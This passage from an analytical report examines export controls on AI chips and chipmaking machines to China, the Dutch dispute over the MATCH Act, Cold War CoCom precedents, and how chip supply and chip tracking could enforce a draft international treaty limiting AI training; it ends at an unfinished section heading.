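CSIS says the controls were meant to make it too expensive for China to keep up, and were never meant to be a perfect embargo. By that standard they have had some success. How much a delay of several months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic and others argue that models may soon be able to build their own successors, which could make a short lead decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, plays this down as another step in normal development.

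The controls have not come close to stopping AI in China. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is nearly twice all the compute China had legally imported by the end of 2025. About a third of its chips that year use foreign high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei could make the rest without it.

The controls also have not changed Chinese policy in the direction Washington would like, and it is not clear that anyone has seriously tried to use them for that. The stated purpose of the November rule is to stop companies from countries such as China using American chips to train advanced models, and the United States has not offered to lift the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. Similarly, the American officials who held back a battleship from Stalin never said what they wanted in return for it.

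Huang and his allies would rather sell China chips and keep it dependent on American ones. Washington could then threaten to withhold them, but only if China had been buying them. Chinese companies would probably buy them gladly, but their government restricted the H20 when Washington allowed it and held up the H200, apparently because it thinks dependence is a greater risk than having fewer chips.

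## How long can the United States and its allies keep this control?

China will probably not make advanced chips in volume on its own EUV machines before the early 2030s, and some experts doubt it will manage this within ten years. But the United States and its allies could lose control sooner. They could stop cooperating, and the Dutch government is already fighting an American bill that would sharply reduce ASML's business in China. China could also withhold materials they need. In 2025 it used its dominance of rare earth elements to get several American export controls relaxed or postponed.

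### China's own lithography machines

China has made the most progress on the older, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, and chip factories began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). An immersion machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it focus a wider cone of light and print finer features. The programme's target is 28-nanometre chips, which TSMC was making in 2011.

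Chinese chipmakers make Huawei's AI chips on ASML's DUV machines by exposing each layer several times. A machine that can make 28-nanometre chips may not be accurate enough for these repeated exposures.

Quantity is a bigger problem for China. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably now run over 300 of them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China would need 60 years to replace those machines at five a year, and six years even if it made 50 a year.

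Huawei is trying to speed this up. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). SMIC is testing a DUV machine that Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company, helped develop. The machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Presumably someone took the lenses from used machines or bought them through a middleman. China could hardly get enough lenses that way to build many machines.

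China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished it in Shenzhen early that year, using some parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and James reports that it still had not made one by August 2026. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

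That same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source, which it says uses 90 percent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light source went from 1 watt in 2010 to 250 watts, enough for volume production, in 2018. If its power grew by the same percentage each year, it passed 15 watts around 2014, four years before it reached 250. The start-up's forecast is therefore plausible for the light source alone. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and has to run reliably day and night.

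Korean experts are much more sceptical. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China may be publicizing prototypes to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

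The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things.

| Source of the forecast | What China would have | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, according to Reuters | Working chips made on the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips made on the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
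| Experts in Jo's article | A commercially viable EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |

China could make a working chip in 2030 and still be years away from making millions. ASML took eight years to go from its one-watt machine to volume production. If China takes as long from its 2025 prototype, it will reach volume production in about 2033. Its engineers know that the method works, and some of them helped develop ASML's machines, which should save time. But they cannot buy Zeiss's EUV mirrors or hire ASML's suppliers, so they could easily take longer.

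### The alleged EUV machine in China

In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested to ASML that China already had one of the company's machines, in which case China would not have to wait. ASML denied this and said it had also never shipped China any part specially designed for such a machine.

Unnamed American officials also accused ASML of acting in bad faith by exporting EUV-related equipment, which the company denies. The officials would not show Bloomberg any evidence, saying it was too sensitive. Gore-Langton notes that American officials had raised similar suspicions before without producing proof.

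A single smuggled EUV machine could, in theory, handle the EUV steps for about 2.5 million large AI chips a year, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. This estimate assumes that the machine is ASML's 2018 model, which could print 125 wafers an hour, and that it runs 70 percent of the time. It also assumes that each wafer needs nine EUV steps and has room for 60 chips, half of which work. In practice the machine would make far fewer, if any, because it would soon need parts and maintenance that only ASML provides, and Huawei would still be short of memory.

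The accusation is probably wrong about a complete working machine, because ASML sells only a few dozen a year and would likely notice if one went missing. Parts would be much easier to smuggle. China could not make chips with a few mirrors or a laser, but it could study these parts and use them in its own prototype. An engineer who had worked for an ASML supplier could also help with the prototype without smuggling anything.

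### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the bill that worries the Dutch, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It mainly concerns DUV machines, because China already cannot buy EUV ones. The Netherlands has restricted some DUV exports since September 2023, but ASML still sells other models to China and services the machines it has sold there.

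A US bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other makers of chip equipment 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their machines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The United States would claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, so it would not need the Dutch agreement it needed to stop the EUV sale in 2019.

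The original bill would also have stopped ASML from servicing machines already in China. In the delay formula, this would reduce s, because the machines would probably start to fail much sooner. China would then need replacements before it could make enough of its own.

The Dutch government objects most to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which the Dutch foreign ministry called "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that the bill might stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also complained of a double standard, because the United States still allows some advanced AI chips to be sold to China.

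If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The day before Sjoerdsma spoke, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had issued a declaration stressing the importance of talks on export controls. On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that his cabinet would write to Congress, as the Dutch parliament had already done. He called the bill extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

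ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year. IO+ says that the usual estimate of the bill's cost, $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, covers only servicing, and that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk. ASML could probably survive losing those sales, since demand from AI has given it record sales. But China has adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

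The company's main public argument is that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's development of competing machines, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsors the bill, thinks the competition will come even without the bill. He says China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

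The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the supporters needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. As of 5 December Congress had not yet voted on the final defense bill and could still drop the chip measures, as it dropped a similar measure last year after Nvidia lobbied against it.

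Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act. Companies such as ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. This might give the United States more influence over China than the original version, because Washington could allow repairs as long as China met its demands.

The dispute with the Dutch is over whether to extend the controls to more DUV equipment and who gets to decide. The Dutch are not threatening to sell China EUV machines, so even a bitter quarrel might leave the ban on EUV exports in place. The greater risk is that the Dutch stop helping with enforcement or refuse the next American request. ASML's engineers know where its machines are and which parts customers order. Without that information, the United States would find it much harder to spot smuggling.

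### How CoCom's members fell out

American allies had similar complaints about CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, kept lists of banned technology and made decisions unanimously, so any member could block an addition to the lists or another member's request for an exception. CoCom never had a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls it a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Each government enforced the rules through its own laws, as strictly as it chose.

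The members readily agreed to control weapons but disagreed about civilian goods with military uses, and the Americans kept wanting to ban more of them. American officials pressed for export controls aimed at the wider Soviet economy when the Korean War broke out, and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1976 the Bucy Report, an American government study, argued for controlling the knowledge needed to design and make products, not only the products themselves. It also favored controls on computers for ordinary business use, because they would help Soviet engineers get used to advanced technology.

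This argument was reasonable, but it had no obvious limit, since almost any advanced factory teaches its workers something useful to an army. European governments saw American demands growing while their own companies lost orders. The controls on China caused trouble even earlier. From 1952 a sister committee, ChinCom, banned more exports to China than CoCom banned to the Soviet Union, but China could get many of the extra items through the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the other members followed.

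The worst quarrel, in 1982, was over a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European subsidiaries of American firms, and European companies using American licences, from supplying equipment for it. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up after five months. The MATCH Act would use the same kind of power over foreign companies. The Europeans could keep building turbines they already had licences for, whereas ASML would have to replace its American light sources, which would be harder.

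CoCom lasted for 45 years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that it probably delayed Soviet military technology, in what *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the authoritative study. But the CIA found around 1980 that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at using foreign technology, so its engineers might save years of work from a leak that would have taught Soviet engineers little.

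Fewer governments have to agree on controls for advanced chipmaking machines than in CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. The Dutch government alone can stop sales of EUV machines, and only the Netherlands and Japan have to agree to stop sales of the most advanced DUV machines. China does not have a long list of other sellers to turn to, as Moscow did in the 1930s. But CoCom's members all feared the Soviet army, and few of them traded much with the Soviet Union. The Netherlands and Japan trade far more with China than those members did with the Soviet Union, and the Dutch at least have much less reason to fear it.

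### What China gets from rare earths

Unlike the Soviet Union, China can do the West a lot of damage by cutting off exports such as rare earths. These are 17 metals, some of which go into magnets that stay strong when hot. Cars, wind turbines, missiles and lithography machines use these magnets. China mines well over half of the world's rare earths, refines about 90 percent and makes about the same share of the magnets. The ores are not especially rare, but refining them is difficult and dirty, and most other countries let China take it over.

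In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for several days in May. In the delay formula, s was a few weeks or months, and r was the several years needed to open a mine, a refinery and a magnet factory.

The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. Officials reached a deal in London in June, after which China approved more magnet exports and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had been lobbying hard for this, so China's pressure may not have been the only reason.

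A second round began in September, when the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

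China's clearest gain from this was the suspension of the blacklist rule. The United States also lifted the software controls, but they were only weeks old, so China regained only what it had just lost. It did not obtain an EUV machine or the repeal of the 2022 chip controls. Its leverage has so far worked best against new restrictions that Washington could drop without much embarrassment.

China's threat of retaliation makes it harder to tighten the controls. Its commerce ministry warned in April 2026 that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law, and IO+ says Beijing is likely to restrict raw materials further. European manufacturers could lose their supply of magnets over a law their governments opposed, and the threat alone could divide the suppliers.

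### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

China's use of rare earths as leverage also gave its customers a reason to stop depending on it, though even a rich country with a strong motive can take a long time to do so. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan had begun much earlier, after China held up rare earth shipments during a dispute in 2010. Japan paid for an Australian supplier's expansion, built up stocks and found ways to use less, and its dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade or so.

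Suppliers of chip equipment face the same dilemma. Using their control gives China a reason to replace them, but if they never use it, China can keep buying the machines and build whatever it likes. They could threaten to cut China off later, though the threat would work only if they were willing to carry it out.

Suppose, for illustration, that China would have built its own EUV machines in 2040 if it could have bought ASML's freely, but will build them in 2034 because of the ban. The suppliers will then have kept EUV from China for 15 years, from 2019 to 2034, but lost the chance to threaten a cut-off between 2034 and 2040. Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power by the early 2030s should consider this a good trade. Someone who expects slower progress, or wants leverage for a long-term agreement, might not.

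It is hard to estimate how much the controls have sped up China's development of chipmaking machines. China was already trying to make its own chips and machines before the controls began. SMEE, its best-known lithography company, dates from 2002. The government set up a large chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets for replacing foreign technology in 2015. CXMT, the memory maker, started in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States blacklisted it.

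But Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy the lithography machines that this policy produced. SMIC could get better ones from ASML, and in 2018 it reportedly ordered an EUV machine. A new lithography machine improves mainly through use, because engineers find its faults when a factory runs thousands of wafers through it. Factory managers had no good reason to do this testing while they could buy reliable ASML machines, but the export controls forced more of them to do it.

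Stanciuc's article on Huawei describes the same change. For years China had lithography ambitions and scattered suppliers, but nobody with enough money and influence to make a factory commit to an unproven Chinese machine. Huawei now does this, and probably never would have if the United States had not cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The third round of the state chip fund, in 2024, was also about as large as the first two together. This is fairly good evidence that the controls increased China's effort in lithography.

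The controls also slow Chinese toolmakers down, so more effort may not bring faster progress. They cannot freely buy foreign parts, and since 2022 American citizens have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML's argument accounts for the extra motivation but not for these obstacles, or for what Chinese engineers can learn by studying its latest machines. Moolenaar's argument, on the other hand, doesn't explain why Chinese factories chose foreign machines for so long when they could get them.

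The results so far fit either view. China's first immersion machines reached factories about three years after the Dutch restricted some DUV exports, which might suggest that the restrictions sped up China's work. But SMEE had been trying to build such a machine since well before then, and may already have been close to finishing one. A better test would be to see which of two similar machines China replaced first, one it could still buy or one it could not. EUV and DUV machines are a poor pair for this test because EUV machines are much harder to build.

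The controls have probably brought forward China's own DUV machines by a few years, and its EUV machines by an amount that nobody can estimate well. Lifting the ban on EUV sales would now do little to reverse this effect. China turned down the H20 chip when it could have had it, so it would hardly abandon its EUV program if ASML were allowed to sell there again. The suppliers would therefore gain little leverage and would give up whatever years of delay remain.

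Chinese factories, however, still buy DUV machines from ASML and rely on it to service them. A strict MATCH Act would give many of these factories their first strong reason to switch to Chinese machines. The act would also hurt them most if it came soon, while China can build only about five such machines a year.

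## Could control of chip supply enforce an agreement to limit AI?

Control of chip supply could help enforce an agreement to limit AI, mainly because the few companies that make the chips could record where each one goes. Cutting off a state that cheated would help less, because it would delay a forbidden project only if the project needed many more chips than the state already had. The United States and its allies can cut off China, but China has no similar leverage over the United States, so it would need some other reason to believe that the Americans would comply.

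### Where the talks stand

The United States and China talk about AI safety, but they have not agreed to limit the AI they build. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

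In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests its models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

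When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the closest they have come to agreeing on a limit, but counting chips would not help verify it, because the same chips can run a weapon with or without a human in charge.

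Chips seem to have played no part in these agreements. The United States issued its new rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Bessent said the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

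### A draft treaty

Only researchers have described in detail what an agreement could look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe out humanity. They admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

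The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications), about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed.

The draft uses chip supply to penalize states that cheat, reward states that join, and find out who has what.

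### Cutting off a state that cheats

A government that suspected another of cheating would complain to it and to the Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend force.

Since the Council needs consensus, either China or the United States could block a finding against itself. But the United States could still decide on its own to stop selling chips to China, because the draft allows members to sell chips to one another but does not require them to.

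How much a cut-off would delay a forbidden project depends on how many chips the project needs. If it needs N chips, and the state has S, imports m a month and makes p a month, then the wait is

T = (N − S) ÷ (m + p)

or zero if the state already has enough. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a state has 1 million chips, imports 100,000 a month and makes 50,000. It would take 20 months to reach 4 million. If its suppliers cut it off today, it would take 60 months, so the cut-off would delay the project by 40. But if the project needed only 1 million chips, the state could start at once, and the cut-off would delay nothing.

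The draft's limit is of the second kind. DeepSeek exceeded it with about 2,000 chips, and Chinese companies can already use the equivalent of millions, so cutting off new chips could not stop China from breaking it. A cut-off could matter only for a much higher limit, such as a ban on projects that need millions of chips.

Better algorithms weaken the penalty further. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study, say that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table applies this rate and a slower one to the invented state, with times given to the nearest half month.

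| Chips needed for the project | With imports | Without imports | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 4 million | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Halve every year | 9 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Fall to a third every year | 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 |

At the fastest rate, a cut-off that would otherwise have delayed the state by more than three years delays it by about three and a half months. The state's original million chips would be enough after 15 months, even if it made and imported no more.

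An agreement sets a fixed limit, and better algorithms bring everyone closer to it, even if they don't change the balance in a race. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Chip controls can't enforce that ban, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total.

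A penalty that also affected the chips a state already had would be much stronger. Some proposals would build such a penalty into the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying AI agreements. Four include a way to switch chips off remotely, and three include licences that a chip must renew regularly to keep working.

If 600,000 of the invented state's million chips were imports of this kind and the suppliers disabled them, the state would have 400,000 left and would need 12 months to get back to a million. Its project would then be a year late, whereas a simple cut-off could not delay it at all.

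Such chips do not exist yet in a form that could resist a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the engineering would take two to five years, after which companies would have to make new chips or refit old ones. China would also have to be willing to buy them. It held up the H20 and the H200 apparently because it feared dependence on the United States, so it would hardly want a chip that Washington could switch off.

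### Selling chips to states that join

Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. The United States now refuses to sell China anything faster than the H200, but as a member China could expect to buy Nvidia's best chips. It would have to keep them in monitored facilities and could not use them for the largest training runs, but it could run existing models on them for customers, which is a large part of what companies want chips for.

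It isn't clear that China wants this reward. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. Under the draft, a member could also make and own chips without other states trying to stop it by force, which is as much a threat as a reward.

The offer should work better on countries that make no AI chips. At present, a country that cannot buy from Nvidia may hope to buy from Huawei one day. If the United States and China both joined the agreement and refused to sell to outsiders, those countries would have almost nobody else to buy from. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow the two powers into the treaty, and the structure of the chip industry supports that expectation.

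However, each shipment that rewards good behaviour also weakens the supplier's threat to cut off sales later. After ten months of normal sales, the state in the example would have 2.5 million chips, and a cut-off would then delay its 4-million-chip project by 20 months instead of 40.

The draft deals with this by restricting chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Chips last only a few years, but a lithography machine can make them for much longer. A country could join the treaty, buy the machines, build an industry and leave. So the whole Council would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, to stop members from building a large reserve.

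### Counting the chips

The naval powers could count each other's battleships without inspectors, because nobody could hide a ship that spent three years under construction in a shipyard. A few thousand AI chips fit in an ordinary building, so a treaty on AI needs another way to find out who has how many. The concentration of the chip industry helps most with this.

The draft would first regulate existing chips. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every group of chips in its territory more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move them to declared sites. It would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

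Inspectors would track new AI chips from the manufacture of the memory and processor through packaging, testing and sale, until they reach the declared site. If inspectors could not track a factory's chips this way, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as count them, because the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. On site, they would monitor the chips' power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to verify the owner's account of it. Limiting the speed of the cables between chips could also help, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. With slow enough cables, the owner could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model.

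The weak point is chips that never enter the register. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually spot a data center with 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by its cooling equipment. Not far below that size, data centers look like any other building. The table below also shows how long a hidden data center of each size would take to exceed two different limits, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at about half their top speed. Two of the plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

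| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing; fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very large cooling and power equipment | 3 hours | 4 months |

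A shipping container full of chips could break the stricter limit in a few months without being detected by satellite. The looser limit is far easier to police, since a violator would need a data center large enough to see. But if the computation required keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The looser limit therefore becomes harder to police over time, unless the ban on research holds.

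Tracking chips from the factory avoids much of this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a known site, governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. That first search would be hard. They report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that governments could trace most of the rest, but would still miss about a million.

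Chips in China would be the hardest to count. Nvidia and TSMC can report how many chips they made and who first bought them, but smugglers may have since brought several hundred thousand into China. The Chinese government would have to find and declare these. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, so nobody outside China has reliable records of them. Western control of the supply chain can't help count Huawei's chips, so China would have to allow inspectors into SMIC.

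Koopmanschap and Barten set this difficulty aside. They ask only whether the methods could work technically, and say they did not study how the United States and China would check each other or how anyone should respond to a violation.

### What would restrain the United States?

The United States could break an agreement as easily as China could, but cutting off chip supply works only against the buyer. China would have to rely on American promises that the United States would keep selling it chips for as long as China observed the limits, and that the United States would observe the limits itself. The second promise matters more and is much harder to secure.

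Under the naval treaties, each side could respond to a breach by building more ships itself. If the United States had started an extra battleship, Japan would have had years to start a matching one before the American ship was ready.

If the United States broke the agreement, China could respond only by starting its own forbidden project, with perhaps a fifth as much compute. The United States could cut off China's chip imports at the same time. China would also have little time to respond, because training a large model takes only weeks or months.

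#### Reciprocal inspection

The draft treats the two powers equally on paper. Any training run above 10²² operations in either country would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, so a Chinese inspector could block a run in Texas. Members could also demand surprise inspections of suspicious sites up to 20 times a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

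But a surprise inspection would need the consensus of the Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. This seems to be a drafting flaw, and it would be easy to fix by letting an inspection go ahead unless both governments objected.

Inspection would make secret American cheating difficult. A secret project would also require many people to keep quiet, and American researchers can talk to journalists and sue their employers more easily than Chinese ones can. The draft would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. But inspectors could not stop an open breach. If an American president decided that national security required a larger model, he could send the Chinese inspectors home.

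#### Allied suppliers

In principle, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could restrict the United States' access to advanced chips, as the United States restricts China's. American companies cannot make enough advanced chips without them. An agreement could require these three governments to cut off supplies to any state that breaches it, including the United States.

The draft already partly does this, perhaps unintentionally. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the whole Council's approval, so China could veto ASML's sales to Intel. The veto would matter only if the Dutch government respected it against American wishes. The draft also allows states with special leverage over AI development to be added to the Council, and the Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. Taiwan would be more awkward, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan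 could accept the treaty's inspections without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

The same calculation as for the invented state is much less favourable to enforcement here. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so an American project that needed 4 million could begin the day after allies cut off the country's chip supply. The cut-off would badly hurt American companies over the following years, which might deter a government from cheating for a modest advantage, but would not deter one that expected its new model to settle the contest with China within a year.

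It is also hard to imagine the allies punishing the United States on China's behalf. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. The Dutch are defying Washington over the MATCH Act, but in that case their own company's sales are at stake. Allied suppliers might still be a useful check in less dramatic cases, for example by delaying new equipment while they asked for an explanation.

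#### Staged sales

The United States could sell China a fixed number of chips each month in return for access for inspectors that month, instead of promising years of sales at once. Neither side would then have to trust the other very far. China could keep the chips it had and send the inspectors home if deliveries stopped, and the United States would have lost control of only one month's shipment if China cheated.

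This would help with the promise to sell, but it would not keep the United States within the limits. For that, the United States would also have to give something up in stages, preferably something it could not quickly take back. In 1922 it scrapped partly built ships and gave up the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines. The closest equivalent today might be a cap on chip production, which the draft would permit. Because chips last only a few years, the American stock would shrink under a low enough cap, and rebuilding it would take time that China could use.

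Perhaps no American government would agree to this. But a step like this would probably reassure China more than a promise would, because China could see it happen and would have some warning if the Americans reversed it.

#### China's own leverage

China could threaten to withhold rare earths. This threat worked in 2025 against new American restrictions, and it could probably deter Washington from breaking its promise to sell chips. It would be a poor defence against a forbidden American model, because a shortage of rare-earth magnets does not stop a data center that is already running.

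The draft's last resort is force. If a state were about to build a forbidden system, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. These are the only measures in the draft that could stop the United States quickly. But no treaty clause could make a nuclear power accept an attack on its territory by another nuclear power, and Japan's response to the 1941 oil cut-off shows that a state under pressure may strike sooner than its rival expects.

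None of these restraints would deter cheating nearly as well as the naval powers' ability to build another battleship. Together they might discourage cheating for small gains. Whether China would settle for them depends on what it expects to happen without an agreement. If its leaders think they are losing the race, an agreement that the United States might break could still be better for them than none. Japan accepted 60 percent in 1922 for a similar reason: it expected to do worse in a race.

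### Are chips a poor bargaining chip?

Chatham House thinks export controls are the wrong thing to bargain with. It cites the grey market and more efficient algorithms, but also argues that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and that smaller models needing fewer advanced chips are good enough for many purposes. It also criticizes American policy as too erratic for allies to plan around, with the Trump administration relaxing the controls while Congress tried to tighten them.

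Most of this is about whether the United States can slow China down by itself, not whether chips could support an agreement. For example, the Chinese government now has no reason to stop people from smuggling in Nvidia chips. If it had signed an agreement that it wanted to keep, it would have to register those chips, and it could do far more about smuggling than American customs officers can. But if it meant to cheat, smuggling would remain as bad a problem as it is today.

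If wide use of AI matters more than having the best model, chips become more useful for bargaining in one respect. An agreement like the draft would ban the largest training runs but let companies run existing models for any number of customers. China could then get most of the economic benefit while complying with the limits, and would lose that benefit if it lost access to chips.

The argument about algorithms is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to an agreement than to a race, as the invented example showed. Chatham House's own remedy is to add further controls, such as limits on training compute, checks on who rents computing power, and restrictions on how people may use finished models. The first two require knowing where the chips are. The argument is therefore against relying on chip controls alone, which Scher and colleagues do not propose.

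The complaint about erratic policy seems the most damaging to any plan to trade chips for limits on AI. The H20 was legal, then restricted, then legal again within four months. A Chinese official who was offered ten years of chip sales in return for limits on Chinese AI would have reason to doubt that the offer would last past the next election. Staged sales would reduce this problem but would also make the reward smaller.

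### Would an agreement only help China?

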